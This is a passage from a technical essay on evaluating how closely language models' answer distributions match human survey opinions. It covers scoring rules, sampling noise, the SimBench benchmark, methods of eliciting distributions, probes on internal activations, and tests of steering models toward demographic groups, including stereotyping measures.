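The average absolute distance from individual respondents is one minus the chance of agreeing with a random respondent, so the collapsed model again does best. Its distance is the lowest at 0.40, against 0.48 for the honest model and 0.50 for the flat guess. Like soft accuracy, absolute distance favours the median, which is one when there are 60 ones and 40 zeros. Squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.6, so it favours the honest model whether the researcher aggregates the answers before scoring or the errors afterwards.

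Aggregating a few people's answers only partly solves the problem. If three respondents answer each question, the share who say yes varies from question to question even when the true share is always 60%, and the forecast with the lowest average absolute distance from the observed share is 0.67. With two respondents it is 0.50, but the bias becomes negligible as the groups grow.

Averaging Wasserstein distances over single respondents also favours collapse, here onto the median answer. A researcher can prevent this by squaring the differences between $F_P(k)$ and $F_Q(k)$ before adding them up. Forecasters call the resulting sum the ranked probability score, which is strictly proper and still accounts for the order of the options.

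### Flat guesses and flat targets

A good score against a group's full spread of answers may be weak evidence that the model reflects the group's views. If the group's answers are spread almost evenly over the options, a model with no information about the group can score well by spreading its own answers evenly.

*Speak vs. Know* compared models with 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, using OpinionQA's alignment score and a prompt that did not name any country. Mongolia had the second-highest alignment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an openly available model whose training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. This is probably because Mongolians' survey answers are spread almost evenly across the answer options. The model's verbalized distributions were also very flat, with an average entropy of 87% of the maximum, compared with 77% for the human distributions.

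Comparing the model with a flat guess makes this clearer. The last column shows how much of the flat guess's distance from the public the model removed, calculated from the two scores:

| Country | Model's alignment score | Flat guess's alignment score | Distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

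The raw scores for the United States and Mongolia are almost the same, but the model did far better than a flat guess only for the United States. The remaining 18% for Mongolia could reflect some real similarity, which the study doesn't rule out, but the researchers treat the high rank as an artefact. When they mixed the model's verbalized distribution with its log-probability distribution, which is much less flat, Mongolia fell to tenth place.

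Raw distances also need to be compared with a baseline. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models to reproduce the answers of demographic groups on political, cultural and literary questions. The best result, from Anthropic's Opus, was an average total variation distance of 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing that answers are spread evenly across the options gave 0.363, so Opus reduced the distance by only about 38%.

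### The noise in small samples

Random error in the human shares can make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose a public is split exactly 50/50, a model gives yes a probability of exactly 0.5, and ten annotators answer the question. The annotators will themselves split five to five only about a quarter of the time. The expected total variation distance between the model and their answers is

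$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{X}{10}-\frac12\right|\approx 0.12$$

where $X$ is the number of annotators who say yes. No model can expect to do better on such a question, which is why researchers speak of a noise floor. For an even split among $n$ people, the floor is roughly $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, so it is about 0.04 with 100 people and 0.013 with 1,000.

The floor also depends on the question. With ten annotators, it is about 0.24 for five equally popular options and about 0.06 for two options split 95/5. Models tested on a benchmark with small groups of annotators will therefore seem to do worse on divided questions, even if they predict the true shares on every question.

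Meister and colleagues measured this kind of error. In one of their tests, a model wrote 30 answers in a row, and the researchers computed its distribution from those. To see how much error comes from using only 30 answers, they drew 30 from the true human distribution and compared that sample with the full distribution. The average distance was 0.115, about half the distance for their best model.

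Subtracting such a floor from every model's score would be wrong. In the example with ten annotators, a model that always says yes has an expected distance of 0.50, the same as with a million annotators, because its errors all point in one direction. Noise adds 0.12 to the perfect model's distance but nothing to this model's, so it narrows the gap between good and bad models. It can also hide differences among good ones.

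Squared distance is easier to correct. The expected squared difference between a model's probability and the observed share is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q-\hat p)^2\right]=(q-p)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The noise term is the same for every model, so it doesn't change their expected ranking. Researchers can estimate it as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share, and subtract it.

### SimBench and its zero point

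SimBench, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, scores models relative to a flat guess. It combines 20 existing datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The questions cover opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, gambles, jokes and factual puzzles. One part has 7,167 test cases, each covering all the participants in a dataset, such as US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The other has 6,343 cases covering narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, and uses only questions on which groups differ a lot.

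SimBench's prompt describes a group and tells the model to answer as that group. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model can predict the group's distribution of answers when asked, rather than which views the model expresses by default.

If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ the uniform one, the basic score is

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

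An exact match with the public's distribution of answers scores 100, and a guess that spreads probability evenly across the options scores 0. A model whose distribution is further from the public's than the even guess gets a negative score. Hu and colleagues considered using the majority answer as the baseline, but identifying that answer requires some knowledge of the group, so a score of zero would no longer mean no skill.

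The basic formula breaks down when people are evenly split, because the denominator is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance between human answers and the uniform distribution over the whole dataset $D$ that a test case $i$ belongs to:

$$S_i=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P_i,Q_i)}{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}\mathrm{TVD}(P_j,U_j)}\right)$$

With this change, a flat guess scores zero only when averaged over the dataset. Across the benchmark's first part, human answers are on average 0.335 away from uniform. In a dataset with that average, a flat guess would score 70 on a 60/40 question and −34 on a 95/5 question. SimBench's correction works for overall scores, but it wouldn't fully remove the advantage of a country like Mongolia in a ranking of countries within one dataset. Removing that advantage fully would require a separate baseline for each country, as in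 the table above.

Among the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a score of 40.80 (95% confidence interval 39.96 to 41.64). GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed at about 34.5. Most models scored below 20. Ten scored below zero, which means their predictions were less accurate than assuming that people choose every option equally often.

The score of 40.80 means that the model removed about 41% of the distance between a flat guess and the human answers. Its average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the flat guess. Those two averages imply a 45% reduction, but the benchmark's figure is lower because it divides by each dataset's baseline before averaging. On a typical question, about 19 percentage points of the model's probability would still have to move to other answers to match the human distribution.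 Some of that gap may be sampling noise, because two of the 20 datasets accept groups as small as ten people, though the large surveys require at least 300.

Hu and colleagues also conclude from the score that the best model's predictions are closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one. This doesn't follow, because the score doesn't measure how far the model is from uniform. Suppose 70% of people say yes and the model predicts 82%. The model scores 40 by the basic formula, but its prediction is 0.12 away from the human distribution and 0.32 away from the uniform one.

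Scores also varied widely around the average, depending on the dataset. Models did best on standard surveys of opinions and attitudes, with top scores of around 60 on OpinionQA. They did worse at predicting choices, including those in the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. On Machiavellian traits, belief in conspiracy theories and ratings of jokes, even the best models often did worse than a guess that gave every answer equal probability. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models reluctant to imitate unusual or disapproved views. That could explain the first two results, but it seems to fit the joke ratings less well.

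Larger models generally scored higher. The instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower when it did, at 39.46. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Instruction tuning raised scores on questions where people mostly agree and lowered them where people are most divided.

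The best models in the comparison date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. If the link with general knowledge holds, these should score above 40.80, but eight models are too few to predict reliably by how much. *Speak vs. Know* reports more recent results on versions of the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used. Its six models, which include DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 2026, had an average total variation distance of 0.288 when they wrote out percentages for a named group. That average covers both older and newer models, so it doesn't show how well the best current model would do.

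## How a model's answer distribution is obtained

Total variation and similar measures compare the share of people who give each answer with the model's probability for that answer. Researchers can obtain these probabilities in several ways, and different methods can produce very different distributions for the same model. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (2024), a review of this kind of research, warns that results may depend on the evaluation method.

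### Next-token probabilities

To get a log-probability distribution, the researcher writes out the question with lettered options and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researcher keeps only the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to add up to one. If $p(\ell_y)$ is the probability of the letter for option $y$,

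$$P_M(y)=\frac{p(\ell_y)}{\sum_k p(\ell_k)}$$

Reading the answer distribution from the model's token probabilities takes one call and involves no sampling error, but some providers withhold these probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* requested probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, so an answer letter outside that list has no reported probability.

Rescaling can also hide a refusal. Suppose a model assigns 2% probability to A, 1% to B, and the remaining 97% to words that would begin a refusal. After rescaling, the distribution is 67% for A and 33% for B, which looks like a moderate preference even though the model would almost always decline to answer. Researchers can catch this by reporting the total probability of the answer letters before rescaling.

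### Repeated sampling

A researcher can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. The result depends on the temperature $T$, a setting that changes the probabilities before each draw:

$$p_i(T)\propto p_i^{1/T}$$

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures increase the differences between them, and at 0 the model always gives its most probable answer. A 90/10 preference becomes 96/4 at a temperature of 0.7 and 75/25 at 2, so a sampled distribution means little unless the researcher states the temperature.

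In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) collected ten answers per question and format at a temperature of 0.7. Ten answers are too few to capture rare options reliably, since an option with a 5% probability fails to appear in ten draws about 60% of the time.

When the model replies with a single letter at a temperature of 1, sampling estimates the same distribution as the next-token probabilities, so it doesn't correct collapse. But sampling also works for free-text answers and for models that reason in writing before they answer.

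Another approach is to vary the prompt between samples. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun and colleagues (2024) simulated respondents using only a group's demographic distribution and added up their answers. The resulting distributions were very similar to the US public's, though the fit varied by group and topic.

With this method, the combined distribution can look roughly right even if the model collapses to a single answer for each simulated respondent. Suppose a public consists of two equal-sized groups, one split 80/20 and the other 40/60. If the model always gives each group's majority answer, the combined distribution is 50/50, only 10 points from the true 60/40, although the model has removed all disagreement within the groups.

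### Sequences and written percentages

Meister and colleagues also had models write 30 answers in a single reply, as a string such as ABBBAABDDB, with each letter standing for one simulated respondent. The model can take earlier letters into account, for example by following a run of As with some Bs, which is impossible when each answer comes from a separate call. Each letter accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so the resulting shares are coarse. Smaller models also struggled to follow the format.

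To get a verbalized distribution, the researcher asks the model to write a percentage for each option. This avoids sampling error but changes the task. For the log-probability distribution, *Speak vs. Know* told the model to simulate an answer from a group. For the verbalized distribution, it asked for the distribution of the group's answers, "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". To get the model's default distribution, the researchers left out the group, but the model was still estimating how people in general would answer rather than giving its own answer.

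In an earlier paper, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, the same researchers (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) treated verbalized distributions as the models' own opinions. They chose this method because log-probabilities are badly calibrated and not always available. They found that models aligned well with countries such as the United States and Chile and poorly with Egypt and Myanmar. These differences may partly reflect whose answers the models treat as typical of people in general.

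### Option order, wording and answer format

Models can favour an option because of where it appears in the list. If a model gives 70% to whichever of two options comes first, "Yes" gets 70% in one order and 30% in the other. Averaging over both orders gives 50/50, which exactly matches an evenly divided public even though the model's answers depend only on position. Averaging is still better than using one order, but researchers should also report how much the answers changed between orders. Merzlyakova and colleagues tested six orders for each of 158 gender-related questions from OpinionQA.

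They were mainly interested in the answer format, so they put the same questions to three small models as multiple choice, as statements to rate on an agreement scale, and as open questions. They also used 360 items from BBQ, a test of social bias. One item asks who is bad at maths, after describing a girl who finds a maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing it. Google's Gemma-3-12B chose "undetermined" from the list but answered "the boy" in free text. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B chose the girl but answered "neither of them" in free text.

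Changing the format substantially altered the study's results and reversed some rankings. This is partly because multiple choice forces the model to pick an option, while free text lets it refuse or qualify its answer. For free text, another language model had to sort the replies into the original options, which could introduce errors. The three tested models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent.

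The language of the prompt also matters. When Liu and colleagues asked for percentages without naming a country, the average alignment with Chinese respondents was 0.812 with English prompts and 0.837 with Chinese prompts. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, a study of election forecasts, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used ten versions of their prompt for each country. They point out that there is no principled way yet to decide how many are enough.

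### How much the method changes the score

Meister and colleagues tested whether models can express a distribution they have been given. The prompt stated a biased coin's probability of landing heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. A model that followed the instruction would assign that probability to the token for heads. The log-probabilities were far off from the stated probability, while the 30-letter sequences and the written percentages were much closer. Since the prompt contained the right answer, the error can't have come from not knowing the coin's bias.

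They then compared the methods on survey data from three sources:

- **OpinionQA:** 100 contentious questions, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people in the United States.
- **GlobalOpinionQA:** 100 questions from two international surveys, chosen for high disagreement between countries.
- **NYT Book Opinions:** a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235, with results by party and sex.

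The prompt either named only the group or also gave the group's true answer distributions on five other questions. The table shows the total variation distance from the human answers, averaged over both kinds of prompt and all three datasets. For comparison, guessing that all options are equally popular gave a distance of 0.363.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature-scaled log-probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Written percentages |
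|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Anthropic Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

All three models with available log-probabilities did worse than a uniform guess when measured by log-probabilities, but better than it when they wrote out percentages. GPT-4 scored worst of the three on log-probabilities and best on written percentages. Meister and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities systematically understate how well models can describe a group's opinions.

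Temperature scaling halved GPT-4's distance but reduced Llama 3 70B's only slightly. The scaling can't change the order of the options, so GPT-4's log-probabilities must have been inaccurate largely because they were too extreme.

Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They measure the gap as the percentage by which a model's distance is greater when it samples a sequence than when it writes out percentages. The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Opus.

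Some of this is sampling noise, since a sample of 30 draws from the true human distribution was on average 0.115 away from it. As a rough check, we can treat noise and model error as independent errors, whose squares add up. Noise alone would then raise GPT-3.5's distance from 0.291 to about 0.313, close to the observed 0.318. It would raise Opus's from 0.226 to only about 0.254, far short of the observed 0.325. Noise may therefore explain most of GPT-3.5's gap, but probably not most of Opus's.

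### When the written answer and the chosen answer differ

*Speak vs. Know* compares the most likely answer in each kind of distribution. It calls the log-probability distribution a model's behaviour and the verbalized distribution its knowledge. On the World Values Survey, with prompts that named a country, the two answers differed on 37% of questions, averaged over three models. Neither was consistently closer to the human majority answer.

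On the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used, the average entropy was 32% of the maximum for the log-probability distributions, 85% for the verbalized ones and 75% for the human answers. In distributions as flat as the verbalized ones, the top answer can lead by only a narrow margin, so some of the disagreements may be minor.

The study proposes mixing the two. If $D_{lp}$ is the log-probability distribution and $D_{vb}$ the verbalized one, the combined distribution is

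$$D=w\,D_{lp}+(1-w)\,D_{vb}$$

The study illustrates the answer formats with a question about how important family is. The log-probabilities correspond to 21, 65, 10 and 4% for the four options, and the written percentages are 40, 35, 15 and 10%. With a weight $w$ of 0.2 on the log-probability distribution, the combined distribution is about 36, 41, 14 and 9%. This is close to the written percentages, but the second option is now the most likely, as in the log-probabilities.

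The researchers fit the weight by minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(D,D_{vb})+\lambda\max\left(0,\ \max_{k\neq t}D(k)-D(t)\right)$$

where $t$ is the top answer of the log-probability distribution. The first term keeps the mixture close to the written percentages. The second is a penalty that applies when some other answer is ahead of $t$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. They fitted the weight on four fifths of the questions in each dataset and tested it on the rest.

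Behavioural consistency is the share of questions on which a distribution has the same top answer as the log-probabilities. Averaged over six models and the three datasets, it was 71.6% for the verbalized distribution and 95.6% for the combined one. The total variation distance from the human answers was 28.8% for the verbalized distribution and 33.8% for the combined one.

*Speak vs. Know* calls this rise slight, but the distance grows by about a sixth. The gain in consistency is also partly automatic, because consistency measures agreement with one of the distributions in the mixture. The combined distribution therefore describes the model's choices better than the written percentages do, but predicts people's answers less well. The researchers chose the $\lambda$ that maximized consistency minus distance. A researcher who cares more about predicting people's answers would give distance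 more weight and might prefer the written percentages.

One external check favours the combined distribution. Across 11 countries and regions, the researchers measured how strongly each model's alignment with local survey answers correlated with its score on a test of everyday local knowledge. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the correlation was higher for the combined distribution than for the verbalized one. This suggests that the combined distribution removes some misleading similarity, though 11 places are a small sample and the log-probabilities alone had the highest correlation in four comparisons.

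### Reading opinions from internal activations

Researchers can also use the model's activations instead of its answer. Activations are the numbers the model computes between reading the prompt and producing a token. Researchers run the model on questions for which they have survey data, record the activations, and train a probe, usually a simple linear model, that uses them to predict the distribution of human answers.

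Jahanparast, Hong and Chang applied this approach to 22 demographic groups in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026). It improved alignment with the human answer distribution by 52 to 66% compared with the models' outputs. This was competitive with fine-tuning (further training on the task) and took nearly 300 times less computation. Knowledge of opinions emerged in the middle layers. The researchers trace the discrepancy between this knowledge and the outputs to the unembedding, the last step, in which the model converts activations into token probabilities.

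Hidden knowledge may explain less of the improvement than it seems to. Earlier studies tested models through their next-token outputs. If those outputs are the baseline here, asking the model for percentages might close much of the gap. In the table above, doing so cut the distance by 58% for GPT-4 and 51% for Llama 3 70B, although those figures come from other models and questions. A probe trained on survey answers can also learn from them what people generally say, while the model's own output has had no such training.

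*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Robbani trained a probe on one small component of Mistral-7B, an older and much smaller model than today's leading ones. The probe's predictions were 21 to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's answers, but they recovered almost none of the differences in how groups rank on a given question. For example, if 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes, a probe that predicts 55% for both is off by only 15 points each time. That is much closer than a model that always answers yes, but the probe's predictions show no difference between the parties.

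Ball and colleagues trained probes to recognise the parties' policy positions, without training on survey answers. They used the probes to find the model components associated with each party, then measured how strongly descriptions of voters activated those components. Across seven models and six national elections, the resulting forecasts were often closer to real surveys than the next-token probabilities were. The gains varied by country, by party and by which facts about the voter the prompt included. This is better evidence that models contain usable information about public opinion that their next-token probabilities don't reflect, though it concerns votes rather than moral or political questions in general.

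### Predicting people and answering them

A model may therefore get a high distributional score because it can predict how people answer, even if it doesn't answer users in the same proportions. It could write that 60% of the public says yes and 40% says no, match the survey perfectly, and still say yes nearly every time a user asks for its view. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a chatbot exposes its users to a range of opinions.

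Log-probabilities are only somewhat better for that purpose. They show which answer letter the model would pick in a survey prompt, often while role-playing a member of some group, and few users ask for advice that way. Sampling full replies to realistic questions would be a more direct test. Meister and colleagues considered measuring long-form opinions but stayed with multiple choice because models refuse many controversial questions, it is not fully clear how users would ask them, and automated grading is expensive and can be biased.

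Survey simulation needs a prediction of how people would answer. If a polling organisation wants to know how a draft question might divide the public, it can use the percentages the model writes, regardless of what the model would tell a user who asked the same question. It can then use an ordinary random number generator to draw as many simulated respondents as it likes from those percentages. Meister and colleagues suggest this for models that describe distributions better than they sample from them.

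I think this reply succeeds for single questions, provided the predictions are accurate enough.

Drawing the answers to each question separately loses the connections between a respondent's answers, so the same simulated respondent could support a policy in one answer and reject it in the next. Studying how opinions are related requires a method that keeps each respondent's answers consistent.

Accuracy is the bigger problem. On the two US datasets, Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate how groups would answer. The workers' estimates had an average distance of 0.250 from the true shares, and GPT-4's written percentages were closer, at 0.204. Meister and colleagues note, however, that nobody would base social science on people's guesses about each other. Newer models may predict better, but researchers would need to check this for each use. In *Should You Use LLMs to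 Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour describe the evidence on reliability as mixed and propose inexpensive quality checks for researchers to run before collecting costly survey data on a topic.

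## Scoring a model on its shift to a requested group

A steerability test compares a model's answers with those of the group named in the prompt, such as Republicans or people over 65. Researchers also need the model's answers without a named group, since otherwise they can't tell whether naming the group changed anything.

Write $M_0$ for the model's default distribution, $M_g$ for its distribution when the prompt names group $g$, and $H_g$ for the group's own answers. With a distance $d$, such as total variation, we can separate how far the model moves, how much closer it gets and how far off it remains:

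$$\text{movement}=d(M_0,M_g)$$

$$\text{gain}=d(M_0,H_g)-d(M_g,H_g)$$

$$\text{remaining distance}=d(M_g,H_g)$$

The gain can't exceed the movement, because a model that moves by 0.10 can get at most 0.10 closer to the group. But a model can move a long way without getting any closer, and it can end up close to a group because its default was already close.

Suppose that a group answers 70% yes and 30% no, and that the model's default is 50/50. The table shows five ways the model might answer when the prompt names the group:

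| Steered answers (yes/no) | Movement | Gain | Remaining distance | Top answer is the group's majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 70/30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | Yes |
| 90/10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 98/2 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 40/60 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 | No |

The model that answers 98/2 now gives the group's majority answer almost every time, so it has improved on majority-matching. But its distance from the group has grown from 0.20 to 0.28, which is nearly as bad as answering 40/60 and getting the majority wrong. The log score worsens even more, with the expected penalty rising from 1.00 to 1.71 bits.

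This kind of overshoot is easy to miss on questions where a group mostly agrees. If at least 75% of the group says yes, a model that always says yes is at least as close to the group as the 50/50 default was. A test of steerability therefore needs questions that divide a group, and has to score the full distribution.

### Naming the wrong group

A model can also get closer to a group's answers without responding to which group is named. Suppose the model answers 98/2 by default, and two groups answer 70/30 and 40/60. If naming any group makes the model answer 55/45, its distance falls from 0.28 to 0.15 for the first group and from 0.58 to 0.15 for the second. The model gives the same answer for both groups, yet both gains look like successful steering.

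Researchers can check for this by naming a wrong group $g'$ and comparing the result with the same people's answers:

$$\text{wrong-group margin}=d(M_{g'},H_g)-d(M_g,H_g)$$

The margin is positive if naming the right group brings the model closer than naming the wrong one. In the example it is zero.

Robbani measured this margin in Mistral-7B, using groups defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Replacing the whole identity changed the distance by about 0.004, while the total error was about 0.37. On one question, the real gap between people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 was 11 points, but the model's answers for the two groups differed by only 1.7 points. However, Robbani took the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, which can understate what a model has learned.

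Robbani also shows that a prediction can be close to a group's answers without using any information about that group. For groups defined by age and party, the average of the other groups' real answers was 0.133 away from the target group's real answers, while the model's answers were 0.300 away. A small remaining distance alone is therefore poor evidence of steerability.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, applied a wrong-group control to majority answers. Using OpinionQA questions on which groups' majority answers differ, they measured how often four small models preferred the target group's answer and how often they preferred another group's. By default, both rates were 29.1%. Adding a one-line persona to the prompt barely separated the rates, with 30.2% for the target group and 28.2% for the other.

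Zhao and colleagues got better results by training the models on replies that argued for the group's majority answer. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the target rate to 37.7%, but it also raised the other rate to 30.3%, so part of the improvement was not specific to the group. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another, raised the target rate to 40.6% and lowered the other to 28.0%. The DPO result is good evidence that the models learned something about the group. It doesn't show that they learned how divided the group is, and Zhao and colleagues make no claim about that.

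### How overshooting produces stereotypes

If a model overshoots for several groups, it exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose the public consists of two equally large groups, and 70% of one and 40% of the other answer yes. If the steered model puts these shares at 98% and 5%, the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 93. The average over both groups barely reveals this, since it is 51.5% yes against a true 55%.

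Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measure the exaggeration with a stereotyping index. It uses $\eta^2$, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{total variance}},\qquad \Delta\eta^2=\eta^2_{\text{model}}-\eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

In the example, group membership explains 9% of the variation among people and 87% in the model's answers, so the index is 0.77.

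Chen and colleagues gave four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real survey respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among people in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in a model.

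These are extreme cases. The median index for a given model, prompt and survey was always positive, but mostly between 0.03 and 0.14. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest. The models also exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and misidentified the group with the most extreme views at least half the time. Yet when Chen and colleagues asked for percentages, the overall US distributions were very close to the human ones, with Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.011 to 0.023.

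Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, studied the same problem with the average positions of Democrats and Republicans. If $\mu_R$ and $\mu_D$ are the average survey answers of Republicans and Democrats, they describe a model's estimate for Republicans as

$$\hat\mu_R=\mu_R+\gamma(\mu_R-\mu_D)$$

A positive $\gamma$ means that the model exaggerates a real difference between groups. For example, if Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 means that the model puts Republicans at 6. If it exaggerates equally for Democrats, it puts them at 2, which doubles the gap.

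One weakness of this comparison is that the survey asked people for their own positions, while the models had to place the party, which may be more extreme than its voters. The models still exaggerated more than people who placed the parties on the same scale, which is a better comparison. Warning a model about stereotypes, or asking it to revise or explain its answer, reduced the exaggeration but didn't eliminate it.

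A model can also caricature a group by default. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 approved of Joe Biden with about 99% probability. They then sharpened each political group's distribution of answers until most of the weight was on the majority answer, and found that the model resembled these sharpened versions of liberals and moderates. Anyone who compared only majority answers would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well, although its answers left out the disagreement among them.

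In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that assume one majority answer per group, and suggest that asking for a distribution may make caricature less likely. Chen and colleagues found mixed results. On the World Values Survey, asking for percentages instead of a single answer lowered Llama-3.3-70B's median index from 0.136 to 0.054. On the US survey, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's median index from 0.081 to 0.104.

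How the model learns about a person may matter too. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) compared giving models a short demographic profile with giving them information spread over a conversation. Five of seven models exaggerated the differences between groups when given a profile, but only two did when given a conversation. Even with conversations, all seven produced too little variety among individuals.

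### OpinionQA's three prompts

For OpinionQA in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues named the group in three ways. One prompt began with a multiple-choice question about, say, party affiliation and gave the answer "Democrat". Another contained a short self-description, and the last instructed the model to answer as if it were a Democrat. Their steerability score uses whichever prompt worked best on each question:

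$$\text{steerability}(g)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal Q}\max_{c}\,A\big(M_{g,c}(q),H_g(q)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal Q$ is the set of questions, $c$ runs over the three prompts and $A$ is OpinionQA's alignment score for a single question. The formula measures how close the model ends up to the group's opinions, so Santurkar and colleagues compared the result with the default score to see how much naming the group had helped.

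Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results inflates the model's score. Suppose each of three prompts is equally likely to raise or lower alignment by 0.02, independently of the others. The prompts have no effect on average, but the best of the three raises alignment seven times out of eight, giving an average apparent gain of 0.015. A user who doesn't already know the group's answers can't choose prompts this way.

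Santurkar and colleagues tested 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, and even with this advantage, most models matched the groups only somewhat better after steering. In most cases the fit improved by a similar factor for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others. Adding any persona could produce the same pattern, and only a wrong-group control could rule that out.

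Later studies also found that naming a group often helps little. Kambhatla and colleagues used three surveys and compared five models in their main analysis. When the models wrote out percentages, naming the group raised the average alignment score from 80.1 to 81.1 out of 100. When the researchers sampled five answers instead, the average stayed at 64.0. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), two of five models with personas were further from human opinion than a random baseline. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models used in RLHF and found that most matched demographic groups better without steering.

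Kambhatla and colleagues got much larger gains by correcting the percentages afterwards. They used questions with known answers to fit a regression that turns a model's percentages into estimates of the human shares. This raised the score to 86.2 when the prompt named the group and 85.1 when it didn't, so most of the improvement required no information about the group in the prompt. But the correction made the fit worse for some groups.

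### SimBench's demographic split

SimBench gives a broader picture. The 6,343 cases in its demographic part come from five large surveys, covering Africa, Europe, Latin America, the United States and an international sample. Each case names a single attribute. Hu and colleagues compared a model's score for the group with its score for the general population on the same question:

$$\Delta S=S_{\text{group}}-S_{\text{population}}$$

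All five models in this comparison did worse on groups, with average changes from −1.27 for DeepSeek-V3 to −4.61 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The kind of group mattered more than the model:

| Attribute named in the prompt | Change in SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
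| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Urban or rural residence | −3.17 |
| Employment status | −3.03 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Marital status | −1.80 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

These changes do not show whether steering helped or hurt, because the human target changes along with the prompt. A negative value means the model predicts the group less well than it predicts the population. Naming the group could still have moved the model's predictions closer to that group.

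Hu and colleagues regard the losses as an upper bound because SimBench's demographic questions divide groups sharply. Religious practice may show the largest loss partly because very religious and non-religious people give especially different answers. That would make it a harder test, but users also have the most reason to want a steerable model there, since one answer can't serve both groups.

### Whether the answers fit together

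A model could match a group on every question and still get the relations between questions wrong. For example, in countries where people value family more, they might also respect authority more. Researchers who study cultures care about such patterns, but a score that treats each question separately can't show whether a model reproduces them.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested this with the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They compared two ways of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The first described the group in the prompt, and the second used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of one group.

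On single questions, OpinionGPT was closer to the real groups than the unsteered model was for all ten groups, and closer than persona prompting for eight of them. Persona prompting made the answers less varied, often to the point of collapse, while OpinionGPT often produced more disagreement than the real groups had.

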